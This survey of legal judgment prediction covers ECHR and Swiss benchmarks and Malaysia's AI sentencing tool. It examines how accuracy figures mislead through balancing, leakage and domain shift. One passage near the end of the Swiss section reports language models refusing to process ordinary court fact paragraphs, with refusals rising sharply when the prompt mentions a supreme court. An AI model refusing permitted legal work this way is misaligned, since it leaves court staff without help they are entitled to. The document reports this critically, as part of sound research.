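CAIL2018 leaves out rare offences, and researchers who predict the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights have also concentrated on the most common provisions. Several of them changed the proportion of outcomes too, so the mix of cases in their test sets differs from the Court's real caseload.

The Court decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Nearly all complaints (called "applications") come from individuals, who must first try every effective remedy in their own country. The Court rules separately on each article of the Convention, such as Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life). It publishes its judgments in an online database, HUDOC, under standard headings, so researchers can easily separate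 the facts from the ruling.

### The first studies

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, collected 250 cases on Article 3, 80 on Article 6 and 254 on Article 8. For each article they took every case with the less common outcome and drew an equal number at random from the others, so exactly half the cases were violations. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that adds up positive and negative weights for features of the text. The features were common phrases of one to four words and clusters of related phrases. They trained on nine-tenths of the cases and tested on the rest, repeating this until every case had been tested. Average accuracy was 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

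The model reached 76% accuracy using only the Court's account of the circumstances and 62% using only the section with the legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no section on the law. The researchers explain that the section is missing when the Court finds a case inadmissible, and they counted inadmissible cases as non-violations. However, only 292 cases in the balanced set were non-violations, so at least 68 violation cases must also have lacked the section.

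*The Judge Variable* (2025) recounts that critics faulted the result for its small sample and because others could not reproduce it. One group of critics, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling at the University of Groningen, could not identify the original cases. With the same methods, they consistently got lower scores than Aletras and colleagues had reported. They then downloaded the English judgments in HUDOC and trained a separate model for each of nine articles, again on balanced sets. The models averaged 75% accuracy.

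Two further experiments by the Groningen team showed that this figure was fragile. When they trained models on past cases and tested them on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, depending on the period. The usual procedure mixes cases from all years, so a model may learn from a 2012 judgment and then be tested on one from 2008 about the same problem in the same country. Someone forecasting a real case has no later judgments to learn from, and the Court's case law may also have changed since the training cases.

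The team also trained a model on only the judges' surnames, and it was right 65% of the time. One likely reason is that the judge elected for the accused state always sits on the case, so the surnames indicate which state is accused and, since judges serve fixed terms, roughly when the Court decided. A model that reads the full text may pick up the same information, so much of its accuracy above chance may not come from the merits of the complaint.

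### What 79% would mean on the real caseload

If the 2016 model recognised 79% of violations and 79% of non-violations, 79% of its "violation" predictions on the balanced test would be correct. In a set of 1,000 cases with 100 violations, it would find 79 of the 100 but also flag 21% of the other 900, or 189 cases. Only 79 of its 268 "violation" predictions would then be correct, a precision of 29%.

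The Court's real violation rates are further from 50% than that, and are above or below it depending on which cases one counts. Aletras and colleagues quote the Court's provisional report for 2015, in which about 83,700 applications were declared inadmissible or struck out and 891 judgments decided the merits. Even if every judgment had found a violation, violations would make up only about 1% of the total. One judgment can cover several applications, so the share of applications would be somewhat higher.

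Most cases that reach judgment, by contrast, end in a finding of a violation. The Groningen team counted 1,230 judgments that found a violation of Article 13 (the right to an effective remedy) and 170 that did not. That is 88% violations, close to the share in Saka's training data.

| Cases | Share of violations | "Violation" answers that are right | "No violation" answers that are right | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
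|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 50% | 79% | 79% | 50% |
| Example above | 10% | 29% | 97% | 90% |
| Article 13 judgments | 88% | 96% | 34% | 88% |
| All applications, 2015 | about 1% | about 4% | 99.7% | 99% |

Among Article 13 judgments, the model would be less accurate than a rule that always answers "violation". Two-thirds of its "no violation" answers would be wrong, so a government lawyer who relied on one to contest a case would usually be misled.

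Aletras and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs could help the Court put likely violations at the front of the queue, but most of the applications it flagged would be false alarms. With the 2015 figures, it would flag about 18,300 applications, about 700 of them correctly. That could still be useful, since staff would find most of the serious cases in about a fifth of the applications. But about 190 of the 891 serious cases would be left at the back of the queue, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. Those applicants would wait longer if the Court used the model to order its work, and would lose their cases if it used the model to reject applications.

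Even these numbers hold only if the error rates stay the same, which nobody outside the Court can check. Single judges dismiss most inadmissible applications, and HUDOC does not include those decisions. These applications might be harder to recognise than the cases in the test set, or they might be easier, because many fail on a formality such as a missed deadline.

Balancing the training data is useful because, as the Groningen team point out, a model trained on all the Article 13 cases could score 88% by learning to answer "violation" every time. With balanced data, the model has to learn differences between the two outcomes to score well. Developers can then test it on the natural mix of outcomes, or apply the correction for new base rates described earlier.

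### Cues in the Court's own drafting

In 2019, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras responded to the criticism of the small sample by using neural networks and about 11,000 cases. *The Judge Variable* reports their best accuracy as 82%. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined how a model trained on this dataset reached such scores.

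Of roughly 7,000 training cases, 2,600 were inadmissible ones that the dataset labels "non-violation". That label is legally doubtful, because the Court never considers whether an inadmissible complaint has merit. Including these cases also lets a model predict the label from stock wording and paragraph numbering. In an admissible case, the judgment opens with a section on procedure, which names the applicant's lawyer, and the facts follow. In an inadmissible case, the facts come first and almost always begin with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. Because the dataset includes only the facts, a model can recognise many inadmissible cases by the word "represented", or by paragraph numbers that start lower because no procedure section comes before the facts.

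Santosh and colleagues trained a network on the original text, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its macro-F1 fell to 0.51. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case could also reverse a model's prediction. A standard test would not have exposed either problem, because the test cases came from the same source as the training cases and contained the same cues.

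To find such cues more systematically, the researchers trained small decision trees to predict outcomes from single words and short phrases. They removed the words the trees relied on, trained new trees, and repeated the process. A lawyer who specialises in the Court then sorted these words into legally relevant ones and distractors, which takes much less time than annotating whole cases. Finally, the team used adversarial training. They attached extra components to the network to predict the distracting information, such as the accused state, the text's length or the presence of a suspect word. They then adjusted the main network so that these components predicted poorly while it still predicted the outcome well.

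The researchers judged the correction by comparing the paragraphs that most influenced the network with those an expert had marked as relevant. On the test cases from the 2019 dataset, randomly chosen paragraphs matched the expert's 28% of the time, the original network's 30%, and the corrected network's 34%. The original network was thus hardly better than chance at finding the relevant facts, although its macro-F1 was 0.81. The corrected network's macro-F1 was 0.82, so comparing the scores would not reveal that the original depended on paragraph numbers. The expert annotations cover only 50 test cases. Most of the corrected network's choices still differed from the expert's, so it probably still relies on other such cues.

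A more general leak, which also affects other courts' judgments, is harder to remove. The Court's staff finalise the statement of facts only after the judges have decided, so its wording may reflect the result. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the wording might suit a preferred outcome. They argued, however, that the Court mostly adopts facts that national courts have already established, that it must write them neutrally, and that the parties usually agree on the facts and dispute only their legal meaning. They had no access to the applications, and therefore considered the published facts a reasonable, if sometimes crude, substitute.

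These defences make an openly slanted summary unlikely, but they do not rule out a subtler choice of what to include. A classifier can use even slight regularities in neutral details, such as the paragraph numbers and the word "represented". The Groningen team argued that the facts are available years before the ruling, since the Court sends them to the accused government once it decides to pursue a case. That is a reason to use the early document instead of the version in the final judgment, as the team did in later work.

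### Common and rare articles in LexGLUE

LexGLUE, a collection of legal test sets published by Chalkidis and others in 2022, avoids two of these problems. Its 11,000 human rights cases are all admissible, and it splits them by date, with training cases from 2001 to 2016 and test cases from 2017 to 2019. Models predict which of ten articles the Court found violated and, in a separate task, which articles the applicant claimed were violated.

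LexGLUE covers only the ten articles that come up most often, so, like CAIL2018, it leaves out the rarest provisions. Performance varies even among these ten. In the tests by Santosh and colleagues, the uncorrected network had a micro-F1 of 0.69 and a macro-F1 of 0.59 on violations. On claims, where the task is mostly to recognise the topic, it scored 0.78 and 0.68.

A model can also do well on violations mainly by recognising the topic. If the Court upholds most complaints under an article, spotting that a case concerns that article is nearly enough to predict a violation. Santosh and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter score, which compares violations of an article only with cases where the applicant claimed a violation and the Court found none. The ordinary macro-F1 was 0.59 and the stricter one 0.55. When they told the network which articles the applicant had claimed, information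 the judges would also have, the ordinary macro-F1 rose to 0.68 but the stricter one only to 0.59.

### Articles the model has never seen

Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair (2023), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification*, tested whether a model can apply a new provision to a case, as a lawyer can. Their network takes the facts and the text of one article and outputs yes or no, so in principle it can handle an article that was not in its training data. Even on familiar articles, it raised macro-F1 on violations from 0.61 to 0.67 and micro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.75, compared with a network given only the facts. The larger gain in macro-F1 suggests that the less common articles benefited most.

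The researchers then split the ten articles into two groups of five, each with common and rare ones, trained the network on one group and tested it on the other. Its macro-F1 was 0.64 or 0.68 on the articles it had trained on, depending on the group, and 0.03 or 0.06 on the unseen articles. They also let it read the new articles alongside case facts, without the outcomes, while training it to represent cases under old and new articles similarly. The best macro-F1 on unseen articles was then 0.15. Some of the drop may reflect misleading cues in the court-written facts, which Santosh and colleagues say the network may have learned instead of the law.

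A model does better on an article it has not seen if it was trained on similar ones. The researchers held out the right to property, which a protocol added to the Convention, and trained one network on Articles 6 and 8 and another on Articles 2, 3 and 5 (life, torture and liberty). Their legal expert considered the first two articles related to property and the other three unrelated. With the better training method for each, the network trained on the related articles scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.44. These scores are for yes-or-no predictions on a single article, so they are not comparable with the 0.15. The result suggests checking whether the training data has plenty of cases under articles closely related to a rare provision, and not relying on the model for that provision if it doesn't.

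The study kept its network's language component fixed during training. Current language models, which have been trained on the whole Convention and much commentary on it, would probably do better, but their training data may also include the judgments they are asked to predict.

### Predicting before the court has decided

To measure forecasting, researchers need documents that existed before the decision. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions. The others mostly classified judgments that courts had already written. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues make the same observation in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. Santosh and his co-authors accept this point and call their own task "case outcome classification". They do not advocate using such systems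 in court, but say the data is still useful for studying how the Court's texts relate to the articles of the Convention.

*JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes the public website they built to forecast the Court's decisions. It uses communicated cases, the summaries that the Court publishes early in the proceedings, often years before it rules. The wording of the final judgment cannot leak into the input, because the Court has not written it yet. The site shows each prediction next to the eventual decision, so anyone can count the errors. The same group found that forecasting from such documents was harder than classifying finished judgments.

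*ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) tested predictions from complaints, the documents with which plaintiffs start a lawsuit. Its dataset covers 10,800 US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, from 2012 to 2022. The model could read only the first 2,048 tokens of each text, and it correctly predicted whether the plaintiffs would win in 63% of 200 test cases. Legal experts who read the same complaints were right in 53%. In the cases where the experts felt confident, they were right 60% of the time and the model 67%. The model's stated confidence was also closer to its actual accuracy, with an average gap of about 5 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for the experts.

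The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The experts were final-year law students and employees of Darrow, the legal technology company behind the study. Class actions cover many fields of law, and few lawyers know them all. With 200 cases, 53% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers also chose the test cases at random rather than by date, so the model was trained on lawsuits filed after some of the test cases.

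Semo and colleagues count every settlement as a win (49% of all cases) and every uncontested dismissal as a loss (42%). In about nine cases out of ten, then, the model predicts how the parties ended the dispute rather than what a judge decided. Wins and losses are almost equal in the full collection without resampling, however, so accuracy on this test does not depend on an artificial balance, as the 79% for Strasbourg does.

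Semo and colleagues cite a study of the Indian Supreme Court in which five legal experts agreed with the judges in 94% of cases, while the best model reached 78%. Those experts had read the court's summary of the facts and its reasoning. The courts and cases differ, so the gap between 94% and 53% does not measure the leak precisely. But an expert who reads the court's reasoning has a much easier task than one who has only the plaintiff's complaint.

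### A language model on recent judgments

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on cases about freedom of expression (Article 10). Their early experiments showed that language models had memorised older judgments, especially famous ones, so they used only cases published from April 2025 onwards. The model's training data ran to the end of August 2025, however, and they estimate that about half of the cases could still have been in it.

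The model judged 22 cases under three sets of instructions. It was right in 18 with a plain request, in 17 with a step-by-step method written by a legal expert, and in 17 with a method it had worked out from the Court's official guide to Article 10. Always answering "violation", regardless of the facts, would also have been right in 17. Because only five cases had no violation, the test could hardly have shown whether the model recognises such cases. The plain request's accuracy of 82% looks close to the best results of earlier years, but it is only one case better than always answering "violation".

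The model also had information that no forecaster would have. Its input included about 5,000 words of facts and national law from the finished judgment, along with the list of precedents that the Court cited in its reasoning. Raina and colleagues supplied the list to avoid errors from a search tool. A judge's choice of precedents can hint at the result, so the accuracy score may overstate the model's ability to predict even these cases. The model did not have to decide whether an application was admissible or how much compensation to award. *How Much is a Human Right Worth* (2026) has since provided a separate benchmark for compensation.

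Raina and colleagues reply that accuracy was not their main interest, since a wrong prediction can come from real ambiguity or missing information. They had three senior law students compare the model's reasoning with the Court's and rate its thoroughness from 1 to 5. The model scored 3.95 with the plain request and 4.45 with the expert's method. The more thorough reasoning did not bring more correct predictions, and the correlation between thoroughness and correctness across all rated answers was only 0.08.

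One case, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of them for hidden messages, so it found the restriction proportionate. The model's answers missed this point and scored 2 out of 5 on proportionality. A tendency to answer "violation" does the most harm in cases like this, where the state had a good reason for the restriction.

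## The Swiss Federal Supreme Court: models moved between languages, regions and areas of law

In the Strasbourg experiments, a model did better on an unfamiliar article if it had trained on similar ones. Swiss data allows a broader version of that test. Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Supreme Court, hears appeals from all 26 cantons (the country's states) in civil, criminal, public and social law, and writes each decision in German, French or Italian. The court's caseload is 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office.

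In *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021) released 85,268 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2020, each labelled with its year, area of law and, where known, canton. A model reads the facts and predicts whether the court approved or dismissed the appeal. It is trained on decisions up to 2014 and tested on those from 2017 to 2020.

To get two clear labels, the researchers counted partial approvals as approvals and partial dismissals as dismissals. They also left out about 40% of the decisions whose result they had extracted, including appeals that the court had rejected on formal grounds, which the facts do not mention. A tool in daily use would receive such appeals too, but could only label them "approved" or "dismissed".

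### What always answering "dismissed" would score

About 80% of the test cases are dismissals, so a model that always predicts dismissal is 80.3% accurate on the German cases. Its F1 scores are 0.89 for dismissals and zero for approvals, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.445. Niklaus and colleagues prefer macro-F1 because they care equally about both outcomes and because a model like this is hard to beat on accuracy.

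The best model tested in German and French was a hierarchical BERT, with a separate version trained for each language. It reads the facts in up to four blocks of 512 tokens and then combines the results.

| | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 35,452 | 21,179 | 3,072 |
| Test cases | 9,725 | 6,820 | 812 |
| Approvals among the test cases | 1,915 | 1,264 | 152 |
| Always "dismissed": accuracy | 80.3% | 81.5% | 81.3% |
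| Always "dismissed": macro-F1 | 0.445 | 0.449 | 0.448 |
| Hierarchical BERT: accuracy | 77.1% | 80.2% | 75.8% |
| Hierarchical BERT: macro-F1 | 0.685 | 0.702 | 0.571 |

The model was less accurate in every language than always answering "dismissed". This was partly deliberate, since the researchers oversampled approvals. When they instead raised the penalty for errors on approvals, some models gave every case the same answer. On Italian, one version of XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in about 100 languages, had an accuracy of 81.3% and a macro-F1 of 0.448, exactly the scores for always answering "dismissed".

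Confidence scores were not a reliable warning of errors either. A hierarchical multilingual BERT trained on all three languages had an average confidence of 87% in its correct German answers and 69% in its wrong ones. For Italian, the figures were 89% and 71%. The gap helps identify errors, but many wrong answers would still pass a 70% confidence threshold.

### Scores by area of law, canton and year

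The overall German score hides large differences between areas of law:

| Area | German decisions before the test period | Test cases | Always "dismissed": accuracy | Hierarchical BERT: accuracy | Hierarchical BERT: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public law | 9,595 | 2,587 | 79.4% | 64.8% | 0.537 |
| Criminal law | 8,042 | 2,900 | 79.0% | 88.4% | 0.826 |
| Social law | 8,081 | 2,661 | 80.7% | 75.4% | 0.694 |
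| Civil law | 6,634 | 1,574 | 83.5% | 78.9% | 0.659 |

(The paper prints 661 test cases for social law, but the areas add up to the whole test set only with 2,661.)

The model beat the constant answer only in criminal law. In public law, which includes disputes over tax and building permits, it was wrong in more than a third of cases, even though it had the most earlier decisions to learn from there. A shortage of cases therefore does not explain the difference. Legal experts told Niklaus and colleagues that Swiss criminal case law is more uniform. Court clerks also estimated that they spend about 45% of their drafting time on the facts in criminal cases and about 10% in other cases, so the criminal texts may hold more useful detail. But clerks draft the facts together with the reasoning, so some of the advantage may come from the outcome leaking into the facts, as in the Strasbourg data.

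Insurance law makes up 15% of the German decisions but has no cases in the German test set, so a user would have no score for it.

For the cantons, the researchers analysed the French decisions:

| Canton | Training cases | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 6,017 | 0.718 |
| Vaud | 5,684 | 0.711 |
| Valais | 1,399 | 0.640 |
| Neuchâtel | 1,226 | 0.708 |
| Fribourg | 1,121 | 0.681 |
| Jura | 425 | 0.742 |
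| Bern | 332 | 0.592 |

Jura has the best score and Bern the worst, although both have few training cases. Neither score is very reliable. The collection has only 469 French decisions from Bern, which leaves at most 137 for testing after training. At the canton's approval rate of 9.5%, about 13 of those would be approvals, and recognising two more of them would change the score noticeably.

Performance declined less over time than in Strasbourg. With the same training cases throughout, macro-F1 on German-language cases was 0.695 for 2017 and between 0.676 and 0.685 for the next three years. The length of the facts mattered more than the year. With a version of BERT that takes longer input, macro-F1 was 0.72 on the 5,479 cases with up to 512 tokens of facts and 0.60 on the 788 cases with 1,025 to 2,048 tokens.

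### When cases in another language help

In the follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) first changed how their software handles the empty blocks left when a text is short. With this fix and some retuning, the macro-F1 for Italian rose from 0.571 to 0.682 on the same 3,072 training cases, while German rose only from 0.685 to 0.696. Much of the Italian shortfall that had seemed due to scarce data was thus due to a technical fault, which was barely visible in the German results, although German had twelve times as many test cases.

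They then trained XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) on different combinations of languages. The table gives the macro-F1, with the number of training cases in brackets.

| Training data | Test on German | Test on French | Test on Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language only | 0.682 (35,452) | 0.699 (21,179) | 0.659 (3,072) |
| The other two languages only | 0.584 (24,251) | 0.587 (38,524) | 0.681 (56,631) |
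| All three languages | 0.689 (59,703) | 0.711 (59,703) | 0.689 (59,703) |
| All three, plus machine translations | 0.702 (about 180,000) | 0.715 (about 180,000) | 0.721 (about 180,000) |

For Italian, training on 56,631 German and French cases gave slightly better results than training on 3,072 Italian ones. For German and French, removing the language's own cases from the training set lowered the score by 10 or 11 points. Niklaus and colleagues point out that French and Italian share much of their vocabulary, which would explain why Italian gained from French cases while French gained little from a training set that was mostly German.

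The small Italian test set limits how reliable these numbers are. If a model finds 60% of the 152 approvals, its true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 68%. The gap between 0.659 and 0.681 could easily be due to chance. The standard deviations in the paper do not reflect the uncertainty from the small test set, since they come from repeating the training on the same data and not from drawing new test cases. The gain from combining all languages and translations is more convincing because it is larger for Italian and also appears in the other two languages.

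### When a model trained on one area fails on another

The researchers also trained models on one area of law each and tested them on all four. Each training set included machine translations, so every model was trained on every language. The second column gives the approximate number of decisions before translation.

| Trained on | Training decisions | Public | Civil | Criminal | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
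| Public law | 15,200 | 0.564 | 0.522 | 0.597 | 0.601 |
| Civil law | 11,500 | 0.444 | 0.642 | 0.455 | 0.436 |
| Criminal law | 11,800 | 0.408 | 0.558 | 0.845 | 0.611 |
| Social law | 9,700 | 0.526 | 0.566 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| All areas | 60,000 | 0.580 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.702 |

Always answering "dismissed" scores about 0.45 here. The civil-law model scored no higher than that on any other area of law, and the criminal-law model scored lower on public law. The models had learned patterns that held only in their own area. Too little data doesn't explain the results, since every training set had thousands of cases.

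A developer who trained and tested a tool on criminal appeals would measure 0.845, the best result in the table's single-area rows. If a court then used the tool for public-law appeals, its answers would be worthless, and only a test on public-law cases would show this. The same applies to a tool trained on one offence or moved from one region to another, as happened in Malaysia. Developers should test such tools on each new type of case or make them abstain on types missing from their training data.

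Training one model on all areas of law was the better choice in most comparisons. This combined model matched the criminal specialist on criminal law and matched or beat the other specialists in their own areas. The exception was with adapters, small extra layers that researchers train while leaving most of the original model unchanged. With adapters, the criminal specialist scored 0.863 and the combined model 0.831.

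In six of the eight regional groups, at least one model trained on another region's cases did better than the region's own model. On cases from Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, the model trained on about 2,300 Ticino decisions scored 0.660, while one trained on about 13,400 decisions from the Lake Geneva region scored 0.676. The Ticino model scored only 0.53 to 0.56 on cases from other regions. A model trained on all regions beat every regional model in every region. Niklaus and colleagues could not fully explain the pattern by the number of cases or the mix of legal areas.

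The researchers also translated some 30,000 decisions of the Indian Supreme Court. A model trained only on these averaged 0.49 on Swiss cases, about what random guessing gives. Adding the Indian cases to the Swiss cases and their translations raised the average from 0.713 to 0.720. The researchers have no legal explanation for the gain and suspect that it comes simply from having more cases.

### Higher scores for the wrong reasons

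A model may score better on a small group by using cues that should not count. Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, replaced the name of the lower court in Swiss test cases with that of another. The name takes up about seven words in an average text of 350, and changing it should not affect the merits of an appeal.

Swapping the lower court named in a case changed 0.1% of predictions from approval to dismissal and 1.2% from dismissal to approval when the model was trained only on Italian cases. With a model trained on all three languages and translations, it changed 4.1% and 4.8% respectively. The second model had a higher macro-F1 on Italian cases, 0.712 against 0.678, and part of that gain may come from learning which courts' rulings tend to survive an appeal. That would put appellants from those courts at a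 disadvantage whatever the facts. The percentages are rough because the test used only 23 Italian decisions, but the second model's confidence also shifted more than the first's.

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested several training methods that aim to protect the worst-served groups, using legal data from four jurisdictions, including Switzerland. None consistently narrowed the gaps between groups such as languages, regions and legal areas.

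### Later benchmarks and language models

Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues (2023) built a larger collection in *One Law, Many Languages* that adds cantonal courts, with about 197,000 training cases for predicting the outcome from the facts. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.654 using the facts and 0.871 using the court's reasoning, but that reasoning is available only after a judge has done most of the work on the case. Stern and colleagues would have preferred to use the original complaints, which are not public in Switzerland, and they think courts are unlikely to adopt such predictions soon.

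Without training on the task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.513 and LLaMA-2 scored 0.403 when predicting judgments from the facts of the case. Always answering "dismissed" would score about 0.42. Both models are several generations old, and the researchers used one prompt without refining it, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

The same collection includes a task closer to practical use, in which a model assigns a case to one of 13 narrow areas of law so that staff can send it to the right chamber. Substantive criminal law has about 3,000 training cases, while intellectual property has six and the "other fiscal" category has two. The test set has five intellectual property cases and one "other fiscal" case. In a plain average over 13 areas, that one case could move the macro-F1 by almost eight points. Macro-F1 is meant to give rare classes equal weight, but it becomes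 unreliable when the test set hardly contains them.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested newer language models mostly on other legal tasks. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues found that small Gemini and LLaMA models often scored below 50% on legal reasoning tests such as *LEXam* (2025), which draws on 340 law exams. Accuracy tended to be higher in languages with syntax similar to English. In *Predicting the Court* (2026), Stillwell and Harrington had GPT-5 and three other leading models predict every argued case of a US Supreme Court term. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the usual measures overstated the models' performance.

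Language models can also refuse to process a case, which classifiers do not do. The Federal Supreme Court introduced ChatTF, its own alternative to commercial chatbots, in 2025, and other courts may also want models that they can run in-house. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models of this kind on 1,652 paragraphs of facts from the court's judgments, in English, French and German but not Italian. Llama 3.1 refused 19% of the English paragraphs, and 69% when the prompt began by saying that the request came from a supreme court. The same opening raised the refusal rate of Apertus, a Swiss model, from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing. A refusal is at least visible, unlike a wrong prediction, but a clerk using Apertus with this opening would get refusals nearly eight times as often in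 French as in German.

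## Malaysia's AI Sentencing System: two offences and data from two states

In July 2021, magistrates in Kuala Lumpur began receiving sentence recommendations from a tool built on cases from Sabah and Sarawak, two states on the island of Borneo. The Swiss researchers tested a similar move between regions, but only in experiments.

Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the Sarawak state government, developed the tool with the courts of the two states. It goes by several names, including the AI Sentencing System and AICOS (AI in Court Sentencing). The work took about six months, from identifying the data to consulting lawyers and monitoring the results, according to an interview with the courts' AI committee cited in the law dissertation *Seeing Eye to AI* (Mohd Nizam, 2021).

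A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used the tool on 19 February 2020, when she sentenced two men who had pleaded guilty to possessing small amounts of methamphetamine.

### Two offences with enough data

The courts began with drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act 1952 and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code. According to *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (Sanghvi, See and colleagues, 2022), they chose these offences because the data on them was the richest. The data came from the courts' own database and covered cases from 2014 to 2019.

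Restricting the tool to two offences is a simple form of abstention, and it kept rare provisions out of the tool's scope. For every other offence, the tool gave no recommendation and magistrates looked up past cases as before.

But even an offence with many past cases can have few that resemble a particular defendant's. Sanghvi and colleagues list employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals among the details the tool uses. If each of these six had only two values, there would be 64 combinations. A thousand past cases would average about 16 per combination, and since real cases cluster in some combinations, many others would have one case or none.

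A large database also doesn't ensure that the form captures what matters. One of the fields for rape is whether the victim suffered psychological distress, and the tool accepts only "yes" or "no", so two victims with very different psychological injuries would get the same entry.

The tool had apparently stopped covering rape in the two states by August 2021, when the AI committee told Mohd Nizam that it was available only for drug possession. The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022) also mentions only drug possession in those states. The courts have not publicly explained the change.

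### From the form to a percentage

After the prosecution and defence make their submissions, the magistrate enters the details of the case into the tool, which for drug possession include the weight of the drug and the defendant's age and job history. The AI committee said that it had picked the factors defendants plead most often, and that judges could depart from the recommendation when something else mattered. A defendant with an uncommon mitigating circumstance therefore depends on the magistrate to notice that the tool doesn't account for it.

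Published lists of the system's inputs differ on whether they include past acquittals. Sanghvi and colleagues include them, while the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, lists the prior criminal record instead. The difference may be an error, but if the system does use acquittals, a defendant's sentence could depend on charges that a court rejected.

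The tool then returns a recommendation with a percentage. Simon Siah, a lawyer in Sarawak, told The Star that it shows whether past cases lean towards prison or a fine, and the usual length or amount. The magistrate looks at the facts again and decides.

The method the tool uses to turn the form into a percentage is not public. In January 2020, the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, David Wong, promised to disclose the algorithm (The Sun, 2020), but the details were still confidential the following year. In *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, Khong and Ho (2022) had to guess at the algorithm's components from what the magistrate disclosed in the first judgment, and they discuss two standard methods, linear and logistic regression.

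If they are right, the tool might work like this. Logistic regression adds up a score *s* from the inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and turns it into the probability of prison as opposed to a fine:

*P*(prison) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

Linear regression then estimates the length of the term in a similar way:

months = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (weight of drug) + *b*₂ × (age) + …

Both formulas give an answer for any combination of inputs, including combinations that appear nowhere in the past cases.

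### Public Prosecutor v Denis P. Modili

Denis Modili, a 43-year-old father of seven, pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected to the tool and asked for less than five months in prison, to run alongside the eight months Modili was already serving for taking drugs. The magistrate used the tool anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022) reports that it recommended ten months, with a probability of 54.31%.

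The court told Modili the recommendation before he confirmed his plea. The magistrate then sentenced him to 12 months, partly because drug cases were very common in the area and partly to deter others. On appeal, the High Court cut the sentence to six months. It gave no reasons and did not address Ismail's argument that using the tool was unconstitutional.

The 54.31% could be the probability of a term of about ten months, which would mean the tool had fairly high confidence in the length. The lawyers' descriptions fit better if it is the probability of prison rather than a fine. In that case, the past cases were almost evenly split, and the tool gave a fine a probability of nearly 46%. In the logistic formula, 54.31% corresponds to a score *s* of only 0.17, so a small change in one weight could have changed the recommendation to a fine. A magistrate who reads "ten months" could easily overlook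 how close the two outcomes were. With an abstention threshold of 70%, for example, the tool would have made no recommendation.

Courts have disclosed the tool's recommendation in few cases. These four come from the Blavatnik School of Government's survey and a New Straits Times report, *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020):

| Case | Offence | Recommended | Imposed | After appeal |
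|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modili, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Second defendant, same day | Possessing 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | No appeal reported |
| Adrian Kheung, Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | No appeal reported |
| Sukerdi, Sandakan (Sabah), 2025 | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |

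The second defendant had 16 times as much methamphetamine as Modili but received a shorter recommendation. Modili's record may explain this, or his age, since the other man was 26. The tool may also give the drug's weight too little influence, or even recommend shorter terms for larger amounts. Anyone with access could check this in minutes by entering Modili's details again and changing only the weight. The recommended term should stay the same or rise as the weight increases.

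The High Court's six-month sentence suggests that both the tool and the magistrate were too harsh, but without the judge's reasons it is weak evidence about the tool. Modili was already serving an eight-month sentence that began on 16 December 2019. If the new term ran from the day of sentencing, six months would have ended within days of the old sentence, and the judge may have wanted the two to finish together. The tool could not account for this because its form leaves out any sentence the defendant is already serving.

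The Sun's *AI must remain assistive tool not decision maker says former judge* (2025) covers a speech in which Harmindar Singh Dhaliwal, formerly of Malaysia's highest court, cited the case as proof that human judgment must prevail. The case is an awkward example because the magistrate departed from the recommendation and moved the sentence further from the one the High Court eventually chose, so it was the appeal that protected Modili.

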